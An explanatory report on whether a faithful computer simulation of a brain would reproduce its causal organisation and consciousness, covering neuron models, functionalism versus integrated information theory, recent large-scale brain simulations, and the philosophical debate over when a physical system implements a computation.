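# Does a Faithful Simulation of a Brain Reproduce Its Causal Structure?

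## What a brain simulation does and what it might reproduce

A brain simulation is a computer program that stores the states of a brain's parts, usually its neurons, and repeatedly computes their next states. Neuroscientists use such programs to study how a disease changes a circuit or how a seizure spreads. Philosophers also consider a hypothetical program that tracks one person's brain so closely that the computer, given a voice and a body, would behave exactly as the person would. It is less clear whether the computer would also reproduce the way one event in the brain causes the next. Philosophers and neuroscientists disagree about whether such a machine would feel anything.

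### One cycle of the simulation

A neuron is a cell that holds a voltage across its membrane. Other neurons raise or lower that voltage, mostly at synapses, small junctions where one cell releases a chemical that opens channels in the next. If the voltage climbs past a threshold, the neuron fires, sending a brief electrical pulse, or spike, down its output fibre to its own synapses, where it shifts the voltage of the next cells. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) also lists other influences, including gap junctions, where current passes directly from cell to cell, and the slower effects of hormones, neuromodulators and the surrounding glial cells. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons.

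One of the simplest models of a spiking neuron, the leaky integrate-and-fire model, ignores the slower influences and nearly all of the cell's shape and chemistry. It treats the membrane as a leaky store of charge and keeps one changing number for each neuron, the voltage u. To move forward by a small time step Δt, the program computes

u(t + Δt) = u(t) + (Δt / τ) × [u_rest − u(t) + R × I(t)]

Here I(t) is the current arriving through the synapses, R is the membrane's resistance, u_rest is the voltage at which the cell settles without input, and τ sets how quickly the voltage returns to u_rest. If the computed voltage passes the threshold, the program records a spike and resets the voltage.

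A stored-program computer, the conventional kind, has a processor that reads instructions and data from memory and writes results back. Take a neuron B with a resting voltage of −65 millivolts, a threshold of −50, a τ of 20 milliseconds and a time step of 1 millisecond (the numbers are only for illustration). One cycle then goes like this:

1. The processor reads B's stored voltage, −52, and the marks in memory that show which of the neurons connected to B fired in the previous step.
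2. It adds up the strengths of the synapses from those neurons. Suppose R × I comes to 60 millivolts. The formula gives −52 + (1/20) × (−13 + 60) = −49.65, just past the threshold.
3. It writes a spike mark for B into memory and sets B's stored voltage back to −65.
4. It does the same for every other neuron, advances the simulated clock by 1 millisecond and starts again.

The program keeps the previous step's marks until it has processed every neuron, so the order of processing doesn't affect the result. Richer models use different arithmetic but repeat the same cycle. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the simple model needs 4 to 40 arithmetic operations per neuron for each simulated millisecond, while models that track ion channels or divide the cell into compartments need hundreds or thousands.

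Supercomputers already run this cycle at large scale. Lu and colleagues, in work that Zanichelli and colleagues review, simulated 86 billion simple neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on a cluster of 14,012 graphics processors, taking between 65 and 119 seconds for each second of brain time. They had no map of any person's synapses, so they based the individual connections on brain scans, which gave the density of neurons in each three-millimetre block of tissue and the likelihood of a connection between any two blocks. The Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* describes a smaller but more detailed simulation of a mouse cortex, with 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses. It needed Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer that performs more than 400 quadrillion operations a second, according to the University of Electro-Communications (2025). A faithful simulation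 of a human brain is therefore still hypothetical, and the dispute is over what one would reproduce.

### Three things a simulation might share with a brain

Two systems are functionally equivalent if they give the same outputs for every sequence of inputs. Zanichelli and colleagues imagine a language model trained on someone's diary. It can write in the diarist's style, but if you ask about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will probably invent one. The model matches only a sample of the diarist's outputs, so it falls well short of functional equivalence.

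In another respect the standard is loose, because it ignores everything that happens between input and output. A giant table listing the right response to every possible history of inputs would meet the standard. The neuroscientists Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, make the same point with networks. For any neural network with feedback loops, there is a network without loops that gives the same outputs over a limited number of steps, though it usually needs many more nodes.

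Causal organisation is the pattern of which internal states lead to which others, including what would happen if someone changed a part. The philosopher David Chalmers (2012), in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, calls this pattern causal topology, and excludes from it what the parts are made of and how the links between them work. A system's causal topology stays the same if you stretch it, move it, or swap a neuron for a silicon chip that responds in the same way. A recording of every spike in a brain, played back on a screen, would show the right states in the right order, but it would lack the brain's causal organisation, because blotting out one spike would not change the later ones.

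The third candidate, cause-effect structure, comes from Tononi's integrated information theory (IIT), which identifies consciousness with the cause-effect structure of a physical system. The term covers how the system's physical units, such as neurons or transistors, affect one another. Specifically, it covers how the present state of each unit, and of each combination of units, narrows down the states the system could have been in a moment ago and those it could enter next. Tononi and Koch argue that a silent neuron still narrows the possibilities if it could have fired, but not if a drug has switched it off.

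Systems can behave alike and still differ in cause-effect structure. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) borrows an example from the IIT literature in which three systems, each with three on/off units, compute the same function and have the same overall dynamics. Because their units connect differently, IIT assigns them different cause-effect structures and different amounts of consciousness.

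A two-neuron example helps keep the three ideas separate. In the brain, neuron A excites neuron B through a synapse. In the computer, one memory cell holds A's state and another holds B's.

```
Brain:     neuron A  -- synapse -->  neuron B
Computer:  memory cell A  -->  processor  -->  memory cell B
```

Suppose that, in the worked example, A's synapse supplied 20 of the 60 millivolts that made B fire. If we intervene by changing A's stored mark from "fired" to "silent" before the processor reaches B, the formula gives −52 + (1/20) × (−13 + 40) = −50.65, which is below the threshold, so B does not fire. If the model is accurate, silencing the real neuron A would have had the same result. At the level of neurons, B therefore depends on A in the machine as it does in the brain, and causal organisation consists of such dependence.

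Physically, however, memory cell A holds a charge and does not act directly on memory cell B, which may be at the far end of the chip. The processor reads A and overwrites B, then uses the same few circuits to do this for millions of other pairs. No wire or component is dedicated to carrying A's influence to B. Chalmers regards this as an indirect way of implementing the same causal organisation. Proponents of IIT examine how the physical units, here the memory cells and the processor's circuits, affect one another, and these units are not arranged like neurons.

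### Consciousness and the two classic positions

A system is conscious, in the sense used here, if there is something it is like to be that system, as the philosopher Thomas Nagel put it in 1974. There is something it is like to taste coffee or have a headache, and presumably nothing it is like to be a spoon. Consciousness is separate from clever or purposeful behaviour. Tononi and Koch point to sleepwalkers, who may walk and talk while experiencing little or nothing, and to dreamers, who lie still while having vivid experiences. So even a convincing conversation with a simulated person cannot settle whether anyone is having the experiences described.

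Computational functionalism is the view that performing the right computation is enough for consciousness. Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, define it more strongly, saying the right computation is both necessary and sufficient, but only sufficiency matters for simulated brains. If the view is correct, and a brain is conscious because of a computation its neurons perform, then a computer that really performs the same computation is conscious too.

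The best-known case for that conclusion is Chalmers's *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995), which defends a principle of organisational invariance: "experience is invariant across systems with the same fine-grained functional organization". By functional organisation he means what this report calls causal organisation, a set of components, their possible states, and the rules by which each component's next state depends on the others. The grain is the scale at which one divides a system into parts. It has to be fine because a coarse description of a brain, such as two interacting hemispheres, would also fit a great many unconscious things. Chalmers requires a grain fine enough to determine everything the system is disposed to do, and thinks the level of neurons is probably sufficient.

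An obvious objection to the principle is that a simulated mind is no more a mind than a simulated hurricane is a hurricane. Chalmers agrees that a simulated hurricane is not a hurricane, because a hurricane requires wind and air, just as digestion requires the breakdown of food, and no pattern of dependencies among memory cells provides either. Some properties, however, depend only on the pattern, so a system with the same pattern actually has them. He argues that experience is one of these, mainly through thought experiments in which chips replace a person's neurons a few at a time.

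Tononi and Koch reach the opposite conclusion, writing that even computers running faithful simulations of the human brain "would experience next to nothing". They note that simulating a giant star does not bend space-time around the computer, but they do not rest their case on this comparison, because the computer is as real as the brain and has causes and effects of its own. They think the hardware itself needs to be analysed, and in 2014 they suspected that a large computer would turn out to consist of many tiny systems, each with almost no consciousness. Findlay and colleagues later analysed a very small case, in which a basic stored-program computer perfectly simulated a simple system of on/off units, and found that under IIT the two are not equivalent in experience.

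Both sides of this dispute accept that a machine could be conscious. IIT's proponents do not hold biological naturalism, the view that only living things can be. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Consciousness and AI* puts IIT in a separate category because the properties it relies on are neither computational nor especially biological. According to *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), a silicon brain whose parts affected one another much as neurons do would be conscious in the same sense as we are, while an ordinary computer would not, whatever software it ran. Chalmers does not think that behaviour is enough for consciousness. He calls the Turing test, which judges a machine by its conversation, a weak foundation, and he allows that a giant lookup table might behave like a person and have no mind.

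Both sides therefore look beyond functional equivalence to what goes on inside, but they disagree about whether causal organisation is enough or whether the physical parts must also have the right cause-effect structure. Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, conclude from this that calling something "only a simulation" proves nothing by itself, and that anyone who denies that a simulated brain is conscious has to say which relevant structure it lacks. IIT's proponents answer that it lacks the right physical cause-effect structure, but this answer is only as well supported as IIT itself, and much of the disagreement is about that theory.

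A wrong answer could do serious harm. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) discusses the risks for AI systems, which also apply to simulated brains. If people credit a machine with experiences it lacks, they may divert money, care and legal rights to it at the expense of humans and animals. They may also fail to recognize experiences it does have, and so create beings that suffer and that anyone can copy, speed up or delete. Zanichelli and colleagues report that clinicians would like to try out neurological and psychiatric treatments on simulated brains before trying them on patients. A faithful simulation of severe depression would be an excellent test bed if it had no experiences, but if it did, researchers might be creating a being that suffers.

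### What a judge has to check

The first question about a particular simulation is how detailed it is. A program can reproduce the causal organisation only of the parts it represents, so a model that omits glial cells or hormones may omit something that matters. The next question is whether the machine actually carries out the computation or can merely be described as if it did. If it does carry it out, an assessor can set one part of the running simulation to a chosen state and compare the effects with those of the same change in a brain.

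Passing these checks would establish a good deal about the computation but very little about the hardware, so the judge must then examine how the machine's physical parts affect one another. The answer might be different for a larger or faster computer, a neuromorphic chip (one with a layout or signalling modelled on neurons and synapses), or a quantum computer. The last question is whether the organisation that the simulation has preserved is enough for consciousness, and Chalmers and Tononi could disagree about that even if they agreed on every earlier finding.

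## Choosing the level of detail the simulation must copy

A simulation can only be faithful at some level of detail. Zanichelli and colleagues use "emulation" only for a model that reproduces a brain's internal causal dynamics at a chosen level of biophysical detail. They treat faithfulness separately, as a measure of how closely the model's predictions match the animal.

### The candidate levels

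| Level | What the program keeps | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Brain regions | The average activity of each region | Which neurons fire, and when |
| Point neurons | One or a few numbers per neuron, its spikes and its connections | The cell's shape, ion channels and chemistry |
| Branching neurons with ion channels | The voltage in each segment of the cell and the state of its channels | Most of the chemistry inside and between cells |
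| Molecules | Concentrations or positions of transmitters, ions and proteins | The behaviour of individual atoms |
| Glia and electric fields | Non-neuronal cells, and the fields that active tissue creates | The rest of the body |
| Body | Hormones, senses, muscles and organs | The outside world, unless the program simulates that too |

A simulation becomes more detailed as it goes from modelling brain regions to modelling molecules. At any level of detail, a modeller can also widen its scope by adding glia, electric fields or a body. Glia matter because astrocytes, a type of glia, send slow waves of calcium through the tissue that alter how nearby neurons fire. The weak electric fields around active neurons can also slightly change the voltage of neighbouring cells without any synapse between them.

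Region-level models, which neuroscientists call mean-field models, are more practical than large spiking models. According to *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026), large spiking models need too much computation for researchers to rerun them with many different settings or fit them to one patient, and simpler models need much less. However, two patches of cortex with the same average activity could have quite different neurons firing, and a region-level program would treat them as identical because it tracks averages rather than individual neurons.

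Some of the newest human projects work from data this coarse. Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) describes a plan to record volunteers' brain activity with 7-tesla MRI and a magnetic technique called OPM-MEG while they watch, listen, remember and describe scenes. The team aims to use these recordings to build the most detailed digital model of the human brain. Each measurement pools the activity of many thousands of neurons, so the data cannot show which neuron drives which. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that data collection will take five years and that doubts remain about the model's usefulness and feasibility.

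Most simulations copy some features of the brain in more detail than others. Zanichelli and colleagues score a model separately on its wiring, the share of neurons it includes, its variety of cell types, its plasticity (how synapses change with use), the detail inside each neuron, its neuromodulation and its time resolution. For example, a model can include every neuron of a human brain but connect them at random.

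### When a level is detailed enough

A level of detail is sufficient if the current states of the parts it keeps determine their next states, regardless of the states of the parts it drops. Kanai and Ma call this dynamical closure, or lumpability. *Is the mind a program?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, calls it causal closure.

Let x and y be two complete physical states of a brain, K(x) the part of x that the program keeps, and F(x) the state that follows x under a given input. The level is sufficient if, for every input,

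K(x) = K(y) implies K(F(x)) = K(F(y))

If two brains match at the chosen level of detail and receive the same input, they must still match at that level a moment later, however much they differ in finer detail.

An invented neuron has two branches, each holding some electric charge, and a program keeps only the total, much as a point-neuron model does. The table shows what happens to three such neurons in one step under two rules. Both branches lose half their charge under the first rule, and only the left branch does under the second.

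| Charge at the start (left, right) | Total the program stores | Next total if both branches leak | Next total if only the left leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 0 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 4, 4 | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| 0, 8 | 8 | 4 | 8 |

When both branches leak, a total of 8 always leads to a total of 4, so the program needs to store only the total, and this level of detail is sufficient. When only the left branch leaks, a total of 8 can lead to 4, 6 or 8. If the neuron fires at a total of 5, the program will give the same answer for all three neurons and be wrong about at least one. A better formula would not help, because the program has not stored where the charge was. The modeller has to store the charge in each branch separately, as in models that divide a neuron into compartments.

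A level can fail this test and still fit all of a laboratory's data. If every recording began with equal charges on the two branches, the rule "the next total is three quarters of the present one" would fit them all. It would fail only when an experimenter or a drug put charge on one branch alone, so Kanai and Ma require a level to hold up under interventions as well as ordinary inputs. Zanichelli and colleagues want more experiments that switch chosen neurons on or off, because passive recordings often leave a model's settings undetermined.

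A description can pass the test and contain nothing of interest. For example, "this is a brain" has only one possible state, so its next state can be predicted without error. *Is the mind a program?* therefore also requires the level to capture every detail of the brain's conscious experience and to be simple enough for a computer on Earth to run. Chandaria and colleagues use a similar idea, the critical level, which is the coarsest description that retains whatever consciousness depends on.

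Several levels of the same brain may pass the test. Kanai and Ma leave open which of them matters for consciousness, whereas under IIT, the level that matters is the one with the highest integrated information. Two people could therefore agree that a simulation copies the neuron level perfectly but disagree about whether that is the right level to copy.

### Rounding, noise and approximate copies

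No level of detail short of complete physics copies the brain exactly, because every electron exerts some force on every other. A computer adds more errors because it stores numbers with limited precision and simulates time in discrete steps.

If neuron B from the earlier worked example is at −52 millivolts and the synaptic drive R × I is 53.5 millivolts instead of 60, the one-millisecond update gives −49.975, just above the threshold of −50, so the program records a spike. An exact solution of the same equation over the same millisecond gives −50.025, just below the threshold, so B does not fire. The exact B fires a moment later if the drive continues, but if the drive stops, it never fires, and the program has sent B's targets a spike that should not exist.

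Shorter time steps shrink this error but lengthen the computation, and they don't address noise in the brain itself. Ion channels open and close partly at random, so a real neuron may fire in response to an input on one occasion and not fire in response to the same input on the next. The test changes slightly for a noisy system, requiring that the kept states determine the probabilities of the next states. Kanai and Ma's formal work covers noiseless systems that move in discrete steps, and they leave the extension to noisy and continuous systems open.

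Noise also makes the standard easier to meet. A brain put back into the same state would not repeat its exact sequence of spikes, so a simulation cannot be required to reproduce that sequence either. A fairer standard is that the simulation should differ from the brain no more than the brain would differ from itself across repeated runs from the same state.

Kanai and Ma have a theorem about approximate copies. Let d_org be the distance between two systems' causal organisation, and let d_exp be the distance between their experiences. Suppose experience is stable, which means that there is a constant L such that, for every pair of systems of the relevant kind,

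d_exp ≤ L × d_org

If the simulation's organisation is within ε of the brain's, its experience then differs from the brain's by less than Lε. For example, if L = 2 and the organisational error is below 0.01, the experiences differ by less than 0.02 on whatever scale measures them.

The proof only substitutes ε into the inequality, so the result depends on whether L exists. Neuron B illustrates how it might not. B's output jumps from silence to a spike as the voltage crosses −50, so an arbitrarily small error can flip it, and no constant L can bound the jump. If consciousness switched on at a sharp threshold, an almost perfect simulation of a brain close to the threshold could still get the answer wrong. A simulation of a wide-awake brain, far from the threshold, would be safer.

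Nobody has measured L, and there is no agreed scale for differences in experience. The theorem also cannot correct for a badly chosen level. Kanai and Ma note that if tiny physical differences produced large differences in experience, d_org would have to include those physical differences.

### What researchers have built and checked

Researchers have complete wiring diagrams, or connectomes, only for small animals, and the best-tested simulations are of those animals. For the worm *C. elegans*, Zanichelli and colleagues describe models that link the nervous system to a simulated body and environment and reproduce basic behaviours.

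The most informative check so far is *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024), which simulated an adult fruit fly's brain with leaky integrate-and-fire neurons wired according to its connectome. At a much larger scale, *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) ran a model with as many neurons as a human brain on LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. The table compares these with the two large simulations from the previous section, the 2025 mouse cortex by Kuriyama and colleagues and the 2024 human-scale model by Lu and colleagues.

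| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Neuron model | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly brain, Shiu and colleagues | over 125,000 | about 50 million | Point neurons | One graphics processor is enough |
| Mouse cortex, Kuriyama and colleagues | 9 million | 26 billion | Biophysical neurons | 145,728 nodes of Fugaku |
| Human scale, Lu and colleagues | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | Point neurons | 14,012 graphics processors |
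| Human scale, Feng and colleagues | 86 billion | 100 trillion | Point neurons | 18,432 nodes of LineShine |

When Shiu and colleagues switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons, the activity spread to neurons that respond to taste in real flies and are needed to start feeding. The model also predicted which neurons in the feeding area would drive motor neurons, and the team tested these predictions in living flies by activating the neurons with light. They also used the model to identify a small circuit for grooming the antennae.

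These experiments test causal organisation because they compare the effects of the same intervention on the model and the animal. They cover only a few circuits and mainly measure which neurons respond. The model gives every neuron the same electrical properties, has no background activity, and omits gap junctions and hormones. Its results show that wiring plus a very simple neuron model can predict a surprising amount, but no one has yet compared the model with the whole fly brain from moment to moment.

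Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system* reports that engineers have made a model of a male fly's 166,000 neurons play the video games Doom and Super Mario 64. This is a weaker test of the model, because flies don't play these games and so there is no fly behaviour to compare with the model's.

The mouse simulation models each neuron in far more detail, but its wiring is much less certain. The largest piece of mouse brain with a dense connectome is one cubic millimetre of visual cortex, containing about 120,000 neurons. Modellers have to infer the connections in the rest of the brain from partial data. Zanichelli and colleagues classify work on mice and humans as proof of concept.

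Human-scale models have the same problem, but worse. The largest human sample at synaptic resolution is also about a cubic millimetre, and people have fully corrected the reconstructions of only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. Lu and colleagues' model closely reproduced the brain-scan signals of a resting person. But these scans measure blood oxygen in blocks of tissue that hold millions of neurons, so many different patterns of spikes could produce the same signal.

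Feng and colleagues also built their network from brain scans, and drew the strengths and delays of individual synapses from random distributions. They ran a normal and an epileptic version. In a sample of 5,638 neurons from the sensory cortex, the epileptic version fired in more irregular clusters, roughly as one would expect of epilepsy. But they did not compare these spikes with recordings from a patient, and they acknowledge an apparent mismatch between the output of spiking models and fMRI signals.

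The researchers also kept the synapses fixed, because they judged the evidence on plasticity too thin to set its rules across a whole brain. A brain simulated this way could not store a memory in its synapses. Fixed synapses do let the program use less computer memory. In a test on 0.78% of the brain's regions, the program did not store individual synapses. It regenerated a neuron's synapses each time the neuron fired, using a random-number formula that gives the same result every time. Together with a compressed index, this cut memory use to 21.8% of the baseline. The method works because the synapses were random to begin with. A real person's synapses depend on what that person has lived through, so a program would have to store them.

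Speed has improved unevenly. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) lists earlier simulations of cortex-like networks. On the Japanese K computer, one with 1.86 billion neurons and 11.1 trillion synapses took about 41 minutes to simulate one second of brain time, while another with 6.04 billion neurons and 24.5 trillion synapses took 322 seconds. Lu and colleagues' simulation is clearly faster, at 65 to 119 seconds for a much larger network. Feng and colleagues report about 2,900 seconds of computation but not how much brain time it covered, so their speed can't be compared with the others.

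Neuron counts can mislead too. *CORTEX* (2024) mentions a simulated human-scale cerebellum with 68 billion neurons. That is most of the neurons in a human brain, yet people can lose much of the cerebellum and remain conscious.

*Large-Scale Brain Simulation and Disorders of Consciousness* (Farisco, Kotaleski and Evers, 2018) describes five grades of biological fidelity that de Garis and colleagues proposed. The highest grade is for models that could connect to a living brain or body and take over the work of the part they copy. The lowest is for models that only demonstrate what the hardware can handle, with no claim from their builders that they match real data. The human-scale runs rank near the bottom, though those that their builders compared with scans rank a little higher.

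Zanichelli and colleagues rated many models on ten dimensions, and none scored highly on all of them. They also note that any check on a model is limited because no one has recorded more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once with single-spike precision. To address this, they propose collecting wiring, activity and molecular data from the same individual worm, fish or fly and finding out which details a faithful model needs, which would in effect run the sufficiency test by experiment.

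### Does the brain have a software level?

A computer program has a level that clearly passes the test. To predict what a spreadsheet will show, you need the formulas and the data but not the voltages in the chip. *Is the mind a program?* argues that the brain has no such level. It disputes the practical claim that a computer on Earth could simulate a human brain in real time, at some level above the molecular, and so produce the same conscious experience as that brain.

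Part of the argument is about evolution. Engineers separate software from hardware so that one program can run on many machines. A brain only ever has to run one mind, so it gains nothing from the separation, which takes energy. Natural selection also builds new mechanisms from existing ones, which leaves them dependent on one another.

The other part is about chemistry, mainly ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy. ATP also carries the astrocytes' calcium waves. Outside the cell it breaks down into adenosine, which inhibits spiking and seems to drive the need for sleep. Inside the cell it helps produce another molecule that can change a neuron's response in less than a second. Leaving ATP out of the simulation might therefore change which neurons fire. Including it means also tracking whatever moves it around, such as ion channels and temperature, and each addition requires further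 additions.

The neuroscientists Milinkovic and Aru (2026), whom Chandaria and colleagues cite, make a related argument that the brain's scales depend on one another, so its computation doesn't happen at any single scale. They also argue that brains compute with continuous quantities as well as discrete spikes.

I find the evolutionary part weaker, because averaging can produce a self-contained level without a designer. Nobody designed gases, yet temperature, pressure and volume predict a great deal about a gas without information about individual molecules.

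ATP is the harder case. Commenters on the essay replied that the critic has to show that a mechanism plays a major part in the computation, not just that it has some effect on firing. Leaving out ATP's fluctuations might only remove a source of error, or a few extra lines of code might stand in for them. They also noted that a laptop runs programs even though it is not perfectly closed either, since a loose wire can change what it does. The essay's author accepted that closure comes in degrees but answered that, with so many candidate mechanisms, at least one probably matters.

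Caffeine blocks adenosine's effect on neurons, which makes a coffee drinker more alert but leaves them the same conscious person. So a good model should include adenosine, though perhaps as one slowly changing number for each patch of tissue rather than as trillions of separate molecules. The experiments on small animals could begin to show whether that simplification works for every such mechanism.

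Even if the essay is right, it shows only that a simulation that missed some of the chemistry might not have the same experience as the original brain. The simulation could still have some experience, and the author leaves that question for later.

### Computable, tractable and preserved

Chandaria and colleagues separate three claims that people conflate when they argue that a computer must be able to reproduce a mind because it can compute anything.

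One assumption is that the brain's dynamics are computable in principle. To support it, the argument needs a physical version of the Church-Turing thesis, on which a Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory, can simulate any physical system as accurately as we like. This version is stronger and more controversial than the original thesis, which holds that a Turing machine can compute any function a person could work out by a systematic procedure and does not cover which physical processes are computations.

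Chandaria and colleagues report that the mainstream view treats the brain as a classical system that standard numerical methods could simulate, though a minority argue for quantum effects. They also cite Siegelmann's result that networks with continuously variable connection strengths could in principle compute functions that no Turing machine can. But that result requires connection strengths with unlimited precision, and the random opening of ion channels would probably obscure all but the first few digits.

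A computable simulation may still be intractable, meaning that no machine we could build would finish it. Whether it is depends almost entirely on the level of detail it copies. Simulations of point neurons at human scale already fit on existing supercomputers, where memory and communication between processors are the main bottlenecks. The Fugaku supercomputer needed 145,728 nodes to simulate 9 million biophysical neurons, and the human cortex alone has about 16 billion neurons, nearly 1,800 times as many. *Is the mind a program?* says that simulating every atom in a brain is far beyond any conventional computer on Earth. If a faithful simulation had to copy the brain at the molecular level, it might be possible in principle but not in practice.

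The remaining claim is that running the simulation preserves the organisation that mental states depend on. A level that passes the sufficiency test yields equations that capture this organisation, but *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) argues that fit is a relation between a description and a mechanism, and does not turn one into the other. Kanai and Ma partly agree. They accept that a file holding a complete connectome does nothing on its own, and they ask whether the physical states of the machine running the model go through the transitions that the equations describe.

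## Checking that the computer really carries out the computation

Even a perfect set of equations for a brain has to run on a physical machine. A machine implements a computation when it really carries it out. In *The Conscious Mind*, Chalmers compares a program to a recipe. A cake can be crumbly although its recipe is not, and similarly, a program has no causes and effects of its own until a machine runs it.

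The obvious definition of implementation is what philosophers call the simple mapping account. It says that a machine implements a computation if its physical states can be paired with the computation's states so that whenever the computation moves from one state to the next, the machine moves between the matching physical states. The account is appealing because whether such a pairing exists doesn't depend on what anyone thinks. But suitable pairings are far too easy to find, and according to *Computation in Context* (2024), most philosophers regard the account as untenable.

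### A rock that runs any program

The philosopher John Searle wrote in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990) that the wall behind him was running WordStar, an early word processor. By his reasoning, a wall has so many moving molecules that some pattern in their movements must have the same form as the program. A big enough wall would then run every program, including any that the brain runs. Sprevak says in *Three Challenges to Chalmers on Computational Implementation* (2012) that a typical wall contains more than 10²⁵ atoms, but that a sceptic can fairly ask Searle to produce the pattern.

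Hilary Putnam had already shown how to produce one in an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988). He used a finite automaton, a machine with a limited number of states and a rule for which state comes next. His example alternates between two states, A and B.

Putnam assumed that a rock never returns to exactly the same total physical state, because radiation and gravity from its changing surroundings keep altering it slightly. So if we divide the time from 12:00 to 12:07 into minutes, the rock's states in the first minute, s1, differ from its states in the second, s2, and so on.

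| Minute starting at | 12:00 | 12:01 | 12:02 | 12:03 | 12:04 | 12:05 | 12:06 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rock's states | s1 | s2 | s3 | s4 | s5 | s6 | s7 |
| Putnam's automaton | A | B | A | B | A | B | A |
| A three-state automaton | P | Q | R | P | Q | R | P |

If "A" means "s1, s3, s5 or s7" and "B" means "s2, s4 or s6", the rock has gone through ABABABA, as the automaton requires. If the same seven states are grouped as in the bottom row, the rock has run a different machine. We could also pair s1 with the complete state of a simulated brain at one millisecond, s2 with its state at the next, and so on. The rock would then have run seven milliseconds of the brain simulation.

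However, you can fill in the table only if you already know which states the automaton goes through. Whoever writes the table therefore does all the computing, and the rock only has to keep changing state.

Putnam concluded that computation cannot be the foundation of a theory of mind. If carrying out the right computation were enough for a mind, and every rock carried out every computation, then every rock would have a mind.

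### States and inputs that did not occur

In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996), Chalmers replied to Putnam that the pairing must also hold for what would have happened under other conditions. If someone had kicked the rock at 12:03, it might have entered a state that appears nowhere in the table. Putnam tried to show that being in A causes the rock to enter B, but his proof uses information about the rock's surroundings during the following minute. Chalmers objects that this comes close to stipulating the next state.

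The table also leaves out any part of the automaton that this run did not use. Suppose the rules include "C leads to D" but the automaton never enters C. Then no state of the rock corresponds to C, so nothing about the rock makes the rule true.

Chalmers then repaired Putnam's argument. The object needs a clock, a part that steps through a fixed sequence whatever happens around it, and a dial, a part that stays wherever someone sets it. The clock's steps stand for a run that starts in A when the dial is at 1, and for a run that starts in C when it is at 2. Every rule now holds reliably, including the rules for states that never came up, and most objects contain parts that can serve as a clock and a dial. Chalmers takes this to show only that an automaton without inputs is too simple to describe a mind, since each of its states has just one possible successor.

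The trick is harder when there are inputs. For example, a lamp might have one button that turns it on if it is off and off if it is on. Over five minutes, someone presses the button in minutes 1, 3 and 4.

| Clock shows | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp at the start of the minute | off | on | on | off | on |
| Button during the minute | pressed | left alone | pressed | pressed | left alone |

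If "off" means "the clock shows 1 or 4" and "on" means "the clock shows 2, 3 or 5", the clock matches the lamp perfectly. But if nobody had pressed the button in minute 1, the lamp would have been off in minute 2, while the clock would still have shown 2, which counts as "on". So the clock matches one history of the lamp but does not implement the lamp's rule.

Even this requirement can be met trivially. Give the device a tape that records every press, so that each history of presses leaves it in a different physical state. You can then pair each state of the tape with the state the lamp would be in after that history, and the pairing never fails. Chalmers shows that any system with such a record, a dial and the right outputs implements every automaton that has those outputs. Suppose one machine prints 0 whatever number you give it, and another tests whether the number is prime and then prints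 0 either way. With a recorder and a dial attached, the first machine would count as testing for primes. If implementation required only this, it would add almost nothing to functional equivalence.

### Building the state from separate parts

Chalmers attributes the problem to the automaton's states, which are single labels with no internal structure. He replaces it with a combinatorial state automaton, whose state is a list [S1, S2, …, Sn]. Each entry has its own rule for how its next value depends on the current entries and the input. For a brain, there could be one entry for each neuron.

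A physical system implements such an automaton if its state divides into parts [s1, s2, …, sn], each in its own region of the system, and a mapping pairs the states of each part with the values of one entry, so that for every rule

[S1, …, Sn] with input I → [S1′, …, Sn′]

the following holds: if the parts are in states that map to S1, …, Sn and the input maps to I, this reliably causes the parts to enter states that map to S1′, …, Sn′. The system's outputs have to match in the same way.

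A computation could have just two entries, A and B, each either silent or firing. B fires next if A is firing now, and A fires next if B is silent now. To implement this, a rock would need separate regions for A and B, and changing either region alone would have to change what the other does next, as these rules specify. Relabelling the rock's history cannot create that dependence.

Chalmers estimates how unlikely a system is to pass by luck. A list of 1,000 entries with ten possible values each has 10¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations, and each must lead to the right one out of 10¹⁰⁰⁰ successors. The chance that an arbitrary set of physical states would do this is less than one in (10¹⁰⁰⁰) raised to the power 10¹⁰⁰⁰. But the estimate assumes that the pairing is fixed before anyone looks at the system, and a critic who may choose it afterwards gets many more attempts. The separate regions are therefore essential.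 Chalmers shows that if the parts may overlap freely, anything that implements the single-label version of an automaton also implements the list version.

Even so, a few false implementations remain. If every part keeps a complete record of all the parts' earlier states, one can work out from any part what every entry ought to be, much as with the lamp's tape. But with three parts, each record triples in length at every step, and after 100 steps it is about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original length. A brain has far more than three parts, so a fake brain of this kind would become too large to fit in the universe within a fraction of a second of brain time. Chalmers thinks that such a system should not count even in principle. He suggests requiring one uniform mechanism behind each transition, but he does not work out the details.

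### What the triviality side answers

Brown (2012), in *Combinatorial-state automata and models of computation*, argues that finite combinatorial automata without inputs still have trivial implementations, very similar to the ones they were meant to rule out. This would affect a simulated brain with no senses. Chalmers uses automata without inputs to model a person who is blind, deaf and paralysed, whose brain has billions of interacting parts. Chalmers can also count stimulation of the optic nerve as an input, since the person's brain would respond to it if it occurred. An assessor can do the same with a simulation by feeding it signals and seeing whether it responds.

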